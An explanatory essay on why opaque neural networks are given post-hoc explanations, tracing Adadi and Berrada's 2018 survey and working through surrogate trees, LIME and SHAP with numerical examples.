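# Why neural networks too complex to understand directly are given post-hoc explanations

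## The argument and its terms

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour produced after the model has finished learning from data, without changing the model. It may be a list of scores for the parts of the input, a few rules, a highlighted picture or a sentence of text. Engineers use such explanations mostly for neural networks, which most current systems use to recognise images, translate text or hold a conversation. Many contain so many interacting numbers that nobody can follow how they get from an input to an output. A common response is to keep the network and explain it through something simpler. Amina Adadi and Mohammed Berrada set out a four-step argument for this in a widely cited 2018 survey. Assessing it requires knowing what a network is and what "following" one would involve.

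### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small calculations of the same form. Each takes place in a unit, or neuron. The unit receives some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed activation function. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write this as

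ν(x) = σ(w·x + b)

where x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights, b the bias and σ the activation function. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, work through a toy network that sorts pictures of animals. Three units feed its output unit for "human", with values of 0.17 for paws, 0.76 for a head of hair and 0.98 for two legs. The weights are 0.2, 12.7 and 10.0, so the weighted sum is 19.486, and adding the bias of −9 gives an output of 10.486. The unit for "dog" receives the same three values, but has a large weight on paws and almost none on the other two. Its weighted sum is about 3, and adding its bias of −5 gives a negative number, which ReLU turns into zero. The network's answer is therefore "human".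 Donner and colleagues warn that the labels are invented for teaching. Real units respond to whatever patterns training has produced, and people try to name those patterns afterwards.

Units sit in layers. The first hidden layer takes the raw inputs, each later layer takes the outputs of the one before, and the last layer gives the answer. Without the activation function, extra layers would add nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

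A training program sets the weights, starting from arbitrary values and using examples with known answers. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. Calculus then gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the average loss. The program changes all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats this many times, a method called gradient descent. Petersen and Zech point out that different sets of weights can give exactly the same function. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves every output unchanged.

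### A small network beside a scorecard

A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units each, and one output unit has 20,301 parameters. Each unit in the hidden and output layers has 100 weights and a bias, so each hidden layer has 10,100 parameters and the output unit has 101. A large language model has billions of parameters.

Doctors have long used much smaller models. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, reproduce one called CHADS₂, which estimates a patient's risk of stroke from five risk factors, each with a whole-number weight. Heart failure, high blood pressure, an age of 75 or more, and diabetes each add one point. An earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply) adds two. A short table converts the total into a risk, which rises from 1.9% for no points to 18.2% for six.

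An 80-year-old with diabetes and high blood pressure has three points and a risk of 5.9%. An earlier stroke would raise the score to five points and the risk to 12.5%. High blood pressure adds one point regardless of the patient's other conditions. A doctor can also easily see what the card leaves out, such as smoking.

A person could also calculate the network's output by hand. One output takes 20,100 multiplications, or about 56 hours at ten seconds each. The calculation still would not give much of a reason for the output, because no input variable has a fixed number of points. For any given set of input values, some of the 200 hidden ReLU units pass on a number and the rest output zero. As long as that pattern holds, the network is equal to a single weighted sum, which a person could read like a scorecard with 100 lines. But different input values can switch some units on or off, which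 changes the points on those lines.

In principle, 200 units allow 2²⁰⁰ patterns, a number with 61 digits, but this maximum is a poor guide to real networks. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that networks with random initial weights have far fewer patterns on average, and in its experiments the number stayed low throughout training.

### Why seeing every weight is not understanding

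Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Researchers understand those lines and teach them to students. After training, the network consists of millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every weight and compute anything they like about the network, but they still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog.

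Lillicrap and Kording argue that neural networks are hard to understand because they are hard to compress. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well, and after any few rules the remaining ones still matter a great deal. A network that recognises objects has to hold many facts that do not follow from one another, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them. On this view, the network has many weights because it has to store so many facts. Lillicrap and Kording leave open whether somebody will find a compact language for describing trained networks.

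Two studies from November 2026 address the same point, using large language models as the readers. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write the weights of a network that plays the computer game Breakout. The network had 20,486 weights, making it almost exactly the size of the one counted above. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each turned the weights back into a program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the team tried. However, only 815 of the weights were nonzero, and they carried out a plan that Astra had made beforehand. The team also trained networks in the ordinary way on three new games. From these networks, Astra could reconstruct where things sit on the board, but it mostly missed how the games work. In Whac-A-Mole, for example, it concluded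 that the player collects moles by stepping on them.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of several image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters each. Claude's local arithmetic was good, and it correctly worked out that one network had stopped training after about three steps. But it identified another network as a classifier of animal pictures, when that network classified satellite photographs of land with 99.57% accuracy. Most of these results came from single runs, but the two studies together suggest that the number of parameters is only part of the difficulty, since a network of about 20,000 weights can be quite readable if somebody designed it and much less so if it came out of training.

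### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people may mean different things when they call a model transparent. The strictest meaning is simulatability, which requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. A person can do this with the stroke scorecard but not with the network of 20,301 parameters. Lipton stresses that size matters more here than the type of model. A weighted sum over thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

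A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that one can put into words, as "diabetes, one point" does. This requires meaningful inputs, and even then the weights can mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Neural networks often have inputs that are easy to interpret, such as plain words or pixels, but hidden units that are hard to interpret.

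Algorithmic transparency is a property of the learning procedure. For linear models, which are weighted sums, mathematicians can prove that training arrives at a unique solution. They have no such guarantee for deep networks. This is consistent with Lillicrap and Kording's remark that the training code is the part they do understand, because someone can understand every line of the code without being able to prove what solution it will reach. Ustun and Rudin offer an unusually strong form of this transparency for scorecards, with an algorithm that can produce a scorecard and a certificate that no other scorecard under the same constraints does better on the training data.

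Lipton contrasts understanding a model's mechanism with post-hoc interpretability, which means learning other things from the model. A post-hoc explanation might be a caption, a picture of what activates a unit, or a set of similar past cases ("this tumour looks like these others"). Lipton notes that humans are interpretable only in this way. A doctor gives reasons for a diagnosis, but the process that produces the reasons may differ from the one that produced the diagnosis. Post-hoc explanations are attractive because the model keeps all its accuracy, but developers who adjust them until people like them may end up with explanations that are plausible but misleading.

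### Complicated or secret

A model without transparency is usually called a "black box", and Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes two senses of the term. A model may be "too complicated for any human to comprehend", or it may be proprietary, with its workings kept secret by its owner. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is a black box because it is secret. It uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that people could understand it if the company published it. A neural network that anyone may download is a black box because it is too complicated to understand, even though nothing about it is secret.

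Secrecy and complexity also have different remedies. Publishing COMPAS would open it to inspection, but publishing a complicated model doesn't make it less complicated. Publication does at least show outsiders which inputs the model uses and let them test it, whereas the owner of a secret model can refuse even that. From here on, "black box" means a model that is too complicated to understand, unless the text mentions secrecy.

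### Proxies, local and global explanations, faithfulness

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) say that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A deep network is too complex to serve as its own explanation, so something simpler has to stand in for it. Lundberg and Lee call this stand-in an "explanation model" and define it as any interpretable approximation of the original model. The term "proxy" is broader and also covers stand-ins that are not models, such as a text.

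A proxy can aim at one output or at all of them. Suppose a lender's model computes ReLU(income − debt). For an applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 1, the output is 4, and a good local explanation is that each extra unit of income adds one and each extra unit of debt takes one away. For an applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 5, the output is 0, and small changes in either number do nothing. Both local explanations are right, each about its own applicant. A global explanation has to cover the two together. Lundberg and Lee state the local requirement as

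g(z′) ≈ f(h(z′)) whenever z′ ≈ x′

Here f is the network, g is the proxy, and x′ is a simplified version of the input, for instance a list of which words are present. The symbol z′ stands for any similar list, and h converts such lists back into inputs the network accepts. The formula does not constrain g far from x′. LIME and the methods that use Shapley values, the best-known ways of building a proxy, are local in this sense.

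The formula also doesn't describe how f arrives at its outputs. In their tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) aim for a functional understanding, meaning how the outputs depend on the inputs, and leave the inner workings aside. Research on those inner workings is now called mechanistic interpretability.

In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's logic. They add that this is hard to check because people have no access to that logic. Agreement between the explanation's outputs and the model's, which some authors call fidelity, is easier to measure, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race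 in the data, so an explanation that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions and still be wrong about what the model computes.

### The argument in four steps

The opening pages of Lundberg and Lee contain nearly the whole case for post-hoc explanation. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Some neural networks are too complex for a person to follow.
2. Their tasks need that complexity, so a simpler model would do worse.
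3. People need reasons for the outputs all the same.
4. A simpler proxy can supply those reasons well enough.

Attempts to work out what the internal parts of networks compute provide the most direct evidence on step 1. If researchers can understand a network this way, it is no longer a black box, at least to them. Such attempts can show that people fail with present tools, but showing that people must always fail would need a mathematical argument.

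Step 2 is a claim about accuracy, and researchers can test it by training simple and complex models on the same data and comparing their errors. The result may depend on the kind of data, since a simple model can use table columns like "age" and "income" much more easily than raw pixels. Madsen and colleagues mention that companies also end up with black boxes because they start with an off-the-shelf, general-purpose model and think about interpretability later. Those companies would want post-hoc explanations even if step 2 were false.

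Cases from medicine, lending and hiring are relevant to step 3, and so is the law. Lipton argues that people ask for reasons when a model's test score leaves out something they care about. A hiring model, for example, should find productive staff, but it should also be legal and fair, and legality and fairness are hard to write into a formula. Madsen and colleagues argue that measuring fairness separately is not enough, because such measurements only catch biases that somebody has thought of. They cite two hiring filters that no standard fairness test would check for: a hospital that needed people to type patient data into a computer accepted only candidates with programming experience, and another employer rejected applicants for a clerk's job if they had not mentioned floor-buffing.

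Step 4 needs two kinds of evidence. Tests on networks whose workings researchers already know can show whether an explanation is faithful. Experiments with people can show whether it helps them, say to predict the next output or notice a mistake. An explanation may pass one test and fail the other, since people may find a faithful explanation useless or be convinced by a false one. Step 2 also places a theoretical limit on step 4. If a simple proxy matched the network on every input, it would be the simple and accurate model that step 2 rules out, so "well enough" in step 4 has to mean less than a perfect match.

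## What Adadi and Berrada's 2018 survey argued

Adadi and Berrada's *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018) reviews others' published research on explaining AI systems, a field called explainable AI, or XAI. It reports no new experiments. The four steps are spread among the review's definitions and lists of methods, so a reader has to put the argument together. The literature index Scinapse lists 3,869 citations of the survey. Researchers still cite it, even in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a paper about what should replace this kind of research.

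### How they chose the papers

Adadi and Berrada searched six databases (Scopus, IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, Google Scholar, CiteSeer and ScienceDirect) and the preprint server arXiv for work from 2004 to 2018. They searched titles, abstracts and keywords for words such as "interpretable", "transparency" and "black box", combined with terms for the technology, such as "machine learning" or "decision tree". Then they checked the works that each paper cites and the works that cite it. This gave them 381 papers, and they mainly discuss the ones that had many citations and covered their topic well.

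A collection of papers like this is good evidence of what a field believed and built, but much weaker evidence that the beliefs are true or the methods work. If a hundred papers repeat that accurate models are hard to follow, all of them may have measured this, or one may have and the other 99 cited it, or none may have. The keyword search is also more likely to find papers by people who already see a problem. It would probably miss someone who fits a short decision tree, finds it accurate enough and never uses the word "interpretable".

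### The field before 2018

Adadi and Berrada trace attempts to explain AI systems to the mid-1970s. The expert systems of the 1980s drew conclusions from knowledge that specialists had supplied, and could list the reasons that led to each one. But these systems were inflexible. Researchers moved on to methods that predicted better, and mostly stopped worrying about explanation.

Rule extraction methods search a trained neural network for rules like those in older expert systems. "Decompositional" methods derive the rules from the network's individual units, "pedagogical" methods ignore the units and learn rules from the network's inputs and outputs, and "eclectic" methods combine the two approaches. A pedagogical method already gives a post-hoc explanation in the modern sense, with the set of rules as the surrogate model. Model distillation also produces a surrogate model, by training a small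 network to copy a large one. Engineers first used it to save time and computing power, and only later to explain the large network.

The topic became much more visible when DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, began to fund it. In its 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, DARPA asked for techniques that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016) reported the agency's view that the most sophisticated systems, such as deep learning, had historically been the least transparent. DARPA wanted users to know why a system did something, when it would fail and when they could trust it.

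The programme began in 2017 with 11 projects and was planned to end in 2021. It was broader than post-hoc explanation. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha list learning more explainable models as one of the programme's tasks, alongside designing good explanation interfaces and studying the psychology of explanation.

Besides DARPA's researchers, Adadi and Berrada described a second group, the academics around the FAT* conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. More than 500 people attended the conference in February 2018. These academics cared mainly about automated decisions with social and commercial effects, while the DARPA projects focused on pattern recognition for security.

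Guidotti and colleagues had recently published a large survey of methods for explaining black boxes, sorted by the type of problem each method solves. Adadi and Berrada found it too narrow, because it covered how the methods work but not how to evaluate them, and too detailed for a reader who wants a quick overview. Their own survey adds sections on measuring explanations and on the people who receive them.

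### From complexity to post-hoc explanation

In the abstract of *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, Adadi and Berrada write that the black-box nature of AI systems "allows powerful predictions, but it cannot be directly explained". In the body of the survey, they tie interpretability to complexity. People can explain a single-layer network through its weights, but this gets harder with more layers.

The most direct remedy is a model that people can follow from the start, and Adadi and Berrada list several. Bayesian Rule Lists produces a list of if-then rules. SLIM builds scoring systems with few variables and small whole-number weights, like the scorecard for stroke risk. They object that such models trade accuracy for interpretability, but they cite earlier publications for this and give no measurements of their own.

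The alternative is to build an accurate black box and then use a separate set of techniques to explain it, a kind of reverse engineering. Adadi and Berrada concede that this can be complicated and costly. They consider a transparent model sufficient if it is accurate for the task and has "a reasonably restricted number of internal components". If the task demands a more complex model, they say post-hoc explanation becomes necessary.

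So post-hoc explanation is the second choice, for cases where an interpretable model is unavailable. *Demystifying Post-hoc Explainability for ML models*, a later guide that draws on the survey, also advises building an interpretable model if it is accurate enough and explaining a black box otherwise. People who agree on this rule can still disagree about almost every application, because they may disagree about how often interpretable models are not accurate enough. Rudin, writing in the same year as the survey, urged people to use transparent models for high-stakes decisions.

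Much also depends on what "accurate for the task" means. It could mean accurate enough to be useful, or as accurate as the best model anyone can build. If a scorecard makes slightly more errors than a network, it may well still be accurate enough to be useful, and then nobody needs a post-hoc explanation. But if the task requires the best available accuracy, only the network qualifies, however small the difference.

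The survey's own evidence also shows that engineers who need a complex model can alter it to make it less opaque, instead of giving up accuracy for a small transparent model or explaining the finished network from outside. Adadi and Berrada describe a group of methods that do this, for example by adding a term to the loss function or extra processing between layers. They even count one neural network, which learns to describe images using a mechanism called attention, among the models that are interpretable by design.

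Belief in a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability was widespread, and Adadi and Berrada's survey documents it. DARPA's call for proposals contained a chart that placed learning methods along a curve from accurate but hard to explain to less accurate but easier to explain. The curve was not drawn from data, and its axes had no numbers. *Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2023) collects several similar pictures and notes that people commonly treat interpretability as inversely proportional to accuracy.

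### Four reasons for explaining, and when they apply

For step 3, Adadi and Berrada found four overlapping reasons in the literature for wanting explanations.

People ask for explanations to *justify* an output, especially an unexpected one. They usually want the reasons for that particular result rather than a description of how the system works in general. The law can require such reasons. Adadi and Berrada cite the "right to explanation" that they find in the European Union's data protection regulation, which took effect on 25 May 2018, and the "reason codes" that lenders must give rejected applicants.

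Explanations also help people *control* a system, since someone who understands its behaviour can find unknown flaws and correct errors sooner. They help people *improve* it, because a user who knows why it gave an output has some idea of what to change. And they may help people *discover* things. AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go far better than any human, has presumably learned strategies that players would like to know. Adadi and Berrada would not be surprised if people one day learned unknown laws of biology, chemistry or physics from explainable models.

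A proxy that serves one of these purposes may fail at another. A rejected borrower may need only the two or three facts that decided the application, but an engineer looking for a bug needs an explanation that reproduces it. A surrogate that matches the network on 95% of inputs could miss the bug if it appears only in the other 5%. Using a proxy for discovery is harder still. If Lillicrap and Kording are right that skill at Go is hard to compress, a proxy short enough for a player to learn would probably leave out most of what makes the program strong.

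Explanations also cost money, both during development and whenever somebody questions the system in use. Adadi and Berrada therefore argue that the need for explanation depends on how opaque the system's complexity makes it and how well its field of application tolerates errors. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), a later review of surveys, likewise warns that making every system explain every decision could reduce efficiency and raise development costs.

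Adadi and Berrada give targeted advertising as an example where there is little need for explanation, because a wrong guess hardly matters. The need is much greater in medical diagnosis, where an error can harm a patient and put doctors off using such systems. The stroke scorecard shows why both conditions matter. The stakes are high, but a doctor can read the card, so it needs no separate explanation.

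In the abstract, Adadi and Berrada call explainable AI the "sine qua non" for steady progress in AI. They are more moderate in the body, where they accept that explainability, though an essential property, is not always necessary. They also discuss the objection from Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, that people could judge a system simply by watching its outputs over time.

The second condition creates a difficulty for step 4. People most need an explanation where errors have serious consequences, and a misleading explanation also does the most harm there. A doctor who trusts a wrong diagnosis because the reasons looked sensible may be worse off than one who was given no reasons and ordered another test. So the standard for "well enough" has to be stricter in a hospital than in an advertising department.

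### Sorting the methods

Adadi and Berrada classify interpretability methods by complexity, scope and dependence on the model. Complexity separates models that are interpretable by design from black boxes with post-hoc explanations. The two can overlap because people can also apply post-hoc methods to simple models, as *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* points out.

Explanations differ in scope, with global ones covering a model's overall behavior and local ones covering a single prediction. Adadi and Berrada consider global explanations useful for decisions about whole populations, such as those on trends in drug use or the climate, but hard to achieve for any model with more than a handful of parameters. For deep networks, researchers mostly use local explanations, which are easier to produce and understand.

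An explanation method is model-specific if it works for only one type of model, and model-agnostic if it works for any. Model-specific methods restrict the choice of model, perhaps to one that predicts less well. With a model-agnostic method, engineers can pick whatever model predicts best and explain it separately. Most of the papers in the survey cover model-agnostic methods, which Adadi and Berrada divide into four families.

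| Family | What the user receives | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Visualisation | A plot or simple model of how outputs depend on inputs | Surrogate models, partial dependence plots, individual conditional expectation plots |
| Knowledge extraction | Rules or a smaller model taken from a network | Rule extraction, model distillation |
| Influence methods | Scores for how much an input or internal part matters | Sensitivity analysis, layer-wise relevance propagation, feature importance |
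| Example-based explanation | Typical and untypical cases, or the smallest change that would alter a decision | Prototypes and criticisms, counterfactual explanations |

The table is a useful overview, but some entries are in odd places. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes scores backwards through a network's layers, and decompositional rule extraction needs access to individual units, so neither works on every model. Distillation trains one model to copy another, which makes the copy a surrogate, but surrogates appear under a different heading. These overlaps matter for judging the evidence because a method that uses the network's weights has information that a method restricted to inputs and outputs lacks.

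### What supports the last step

Adadi and Berrada give some reason to think that a simple proxy could be enough. They rely on a review of work in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, which found that people ask why one thing happened instead of another and settle for one or two causes out of many. Post-hoc explanations resemble this habit. The finding helps to show that people will accept a short explanation, but the one or two causes in it could still be the wrong ones.

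A surrogate is typically a linear model or a decision tree, and Adadi and Berrada state that no theory guarantees that such a simple model represents the complex one well. They also think that model-agnostic methods are less accurate than model-specific ones because they rely on surrogates instead of interpreting the model directly. Model-agnostic methods were still more popular because they were convenient. For example, researchers could use the same tool to compare quite different models.

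Without a theoretical guarantee, step 4 depends on testing, and Adadi and Berrada found few papers that tested explanations. They describe a scheme with three kinds of test: specialists use the explanations in their real work, lay people use them on simpler tasks, or researchers apply a formal measure without participants. The third kind suits types of model that have already done well in experiments with people. All three therefore rely on how people respond to explanations, which doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful to the model.

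## How a proxy explanation is built

Whether a proxy is good enough for step 4 depends on what it is supposed to reproduce, which differs among the common methods. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes an explanation as an interface that people can understand and that is also "an accurate proxy" of the decision maker. "Accurate" could mean copying every output, copying the outputs near one input, or dividing a single output correctly among the inputs.

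The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, the area of a rectangle with sides x₁ and x₂, is enough to show the difference. For the input (2, 3), the output is 6. Suppose a network computes this function, and an engineer who doesn't know the formula wants to explain the 6. Anyone can check the explanations by hand, but the function still has a property that makes networks harder to read than scorecards. Lengthening one side by 1 may add 3 to the area or 300, depending on the length of the other side. Statisticians call this an interaction.

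### Copying the whole model with a small tree

A global surrogate is a small model that imitates the network on all the inputs of interest. To build one, an engineer runs the network on many inputs and trains the surrogate on the network's outputs instead of the true answers. This requires only the ability to run the network and some data showing which inputs are realistic. The surrogate is often a decision tree, a branching series of tests such as "is x₁ greater than 2.5?" Each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds an answer.

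Suppose both sides of the rectangle range evenly from 0 to 5. A tree that tests whether each side is longer than 2.5 has four leaves, and the best answer for each leaf is the average area there. The averages are 1.56 for two short sides, 4.69 for one short and one long, and 14.06 for two long ones. The tree's answer for (2, 3) is therefore 4.69, while the true area is 6. It gives the same answer for (0.1, 2.6), which has an area of 0.26.

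This tree accounts for 72% of the variation in f. Cutting each range into four equal parts raises this to 93% with 16 leaves, and cutting it into eight raises it to 98% with 64 leaves. A larger tree can always match f more closely, but eventually it becomes too large for anyone to read. In the image experiments of *LIMEtree* (2020), surrogate trees of unlimited depth matched the network perfectly because they could grow one leaf for each data point.

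Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an early method of this kind, in the 1990s. A program that learns a tree from ordinary data runs short of examples near the bottom, because every test splits the remaining data. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs and running the network on them, so it has at least 1,000 cases for choosing each test. It also extends the tree wherever it expects the largest gain in agreement with the network. Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 tests and applied the method to networks with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units.

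| Data | Network's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | Accuracy of a tree trained directly on the data (C4.5) | Agreement between TREPAN tree and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA that starts the reading of a gene) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% |
| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

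The last column is the fidelity. On the promoter data, the tree and the network have similar accuracy but disagree on one sequence in seven. Since there are only two possible answers, these figures imply that the tree repeats only about 40% of the network's mistakes. An engineer who studied the tree to find the network's errors would miss most of them.

The heart disease figures are also relevant to step 2. The tree that learned from the network came within 3 percentage points of it, while the tree that learned directly from the 303 patients was more than 13 points behind. Much of the gap between trees and networks on these data therefore came from how the tree was learned, not from what a small tree can express.

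Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, improved the choice of new inputs. Their program estimates how the real data are distributed, then draws extra inputs for whichever branch it is working on. They prove that with enough samples the result approaches the tree that unlimited samples would give. Even that tree may be a poor copy of the model, so the proof doesn't guarantee fidelity. Convergence can also be slow. They extracted ten trees from one model of diabetes risk, using 20,000 samples for each test, and pairs of trees shared 67% of their tests on average, so two engineers using this method on the same model would get noticeably different trees.

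A surrogate with high fidelity may also be a poor predictor. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate closely matched a network that estimates medical insurance costs, with a score of 0.9186, but underperformed at predicting the actual costs.

### Copying the model near one input

An engineer who cares about a single output can build a proxy just for the inputs close to it. The best-known method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It also needs only the ability to run the model. For a text or a picture, it works like this:

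1. Divide the input into parts that a person would recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed. (For a picture, this means turning the patches grey.)
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum with only a few terms to the model's outputs.

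Ribeiro and colleagues write the explanation of an input x as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

f is the model, G is the family of permitted proxies, and "argmin" picks the proxy g that minimizes the expression in brackets. Each z is an altered copy in the format the model accepts, and z′ is the same copy written as a list of ones and zeros that shows which parts are present. L adds up the squared differences between the model's outputs and the proxy's.

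The weight πₓ(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. For text, the penalty is zero for a proxy with up to K words and infinite for a longer one.

Finding the best K words would take too long, so LIME picks them with a standard approximation called Lasso and then fits their weights. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain an output of a model made of 1,000 decision trees, which took less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one output of a large image network took about ten minutes.

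Such an explanation can reveal a problem that a test score doesn't. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the messages held out for testing. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

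For numerical inputs, the engineer can nudge the values instead of removing them. If the nudges to the two sides of the rectangle are random, independent and centred on zero, the best weighted sum is

g(x₁, x₂) = 6 + 3(x₁ − 2) + 2(x₂ − 3)

At (2.1, 3.1), this proxy gives 6.5 and the true area is 6.51. At (4, 5), it gives 16 and the true area is 20. When both sides grow, the rectangle gains a strip along each side and a corner where the strips meet. The proxy includes the strips but omits the corner, which has an area of 0.01 in the first case and 4 in the second. With K = 1, the proxy would also omit one of the strips, leaving 6 + 3(x₁ − 2), which gives 6.3 at (2.1, 3.1).

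The choice of weights can change the explanation too. Suppose the engineer goes back to removing parts, and removes a side by setting it to zero. This allows only four possible copies, with areas of 6, 0, 0 and 0. If all four have the same weight, each side scores 3. If each removal halves a copy's weight, each side scores 4. As σ shrinks and the altered copies lose nearly all their weight, the scores approach 6. The function is the same throughout, so a reader can't interpret the scores without knowing how the engineer set σ.

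Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. First, the parts used in the explanation may not capture what the model relies on. For example, no list of patches can show that a model calls a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone. Second, if the model is strongly curved even close to the input, no weighted sum will fit it well. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) tested this on five datasets by adding layers to the networks being explained, and found that linear LIME lost fidelity more steeply than versions that used trees as the proxy. A linear proxy can still fit a deep ReLU network in a neighbourhood so small that no unit switches on or off, but the explanation then covers very few inputs.

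### Dividing an output among the inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. SHAP, the method of Lundberg and Lee, treats the inputs as players and the model's output as the payoff. The score of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain i. The number of inputs is d, and |S| is the number in the set. The value v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are present, so the second bracket is the change in the output when input i joins them.

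If the inputs arrive one at a time in random order, the fraction in the first bracket is the probability that exactly the inputs in S arrive before i. Each input gets credit for the change in the output when it arrives, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

For the rectangle, an absent side has a length of zero, so the baseline is (0, 0). If x₁ is added first, the area stays at zero and x₂ then gets credit for all 6, while the reverse order gives the 6 to x₁. Averaging over both orders gives each side 3, so the credit doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of order.

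Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. First, the scores and the baseline output add up exactly to the model's output. Second, an absent input gets a score of zero. Third, if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score doesn't fall. Ordinary LIME can lack the first property. With equal weights on the four copies of the rectangle, it gives each side the right share of 3, but its proxy gives the original rectangle an area of 4.5. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of regression, but with weights that make the proxy match the model exactly on the full input and the baseline.

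The proof doesn't specify what it means for an input to be absent. With a baseline of (1, 1), the scores for the rectangle are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, the difference between its area and that of the baseline square. With a baseline of (2, 0), the scores are 0 and 6, because the first side is the same as in the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the same function at (1, 1) to show that such differing scores can all be valid because they are based on different comparisons.

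The baseline is often hard to choose. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), table columns such as age rarely have a neutral value, and the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally shift the result. Many engineers therefore average over a set of background examples instead of using one baseline. But *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing the background changes the Shapley values themselves, not just how accurately they are estimated.

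Even with the background fixed, an absent input can be filled in two ways. Suppose the background consists of two rectangles, (1, 2) and (2, 3). The marginal method takes the absent side from each background rectangle in turn, and gives scores of 1.25 and 0.75. This requires running the model on (2, 2) and (1, 3), which never occur in the data. The conditional method uses only background rectangles that match the known side. Either side alone then identifies the rectangle, so both scores are 1. But this method would give the second side half the credit even if the model ignored it, because the two sides always vary together.

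When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, they defined it with conditional averages. The most common software now uses marginal averages, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026). Someone who reads the original definition and then runs the software may therefore misinterpret the scores.

SHAP requires only a baseline or some background data and a way to run the model on chosen inputs. However, an exact calculation has to cover every subset of the inputs, and 20 inputs have more than a million subsets. Programs usually sample subsets or orderings instead. For models made of decision trees, the TreeSHAP method can calculate SHAP values exactly in reasonable time.

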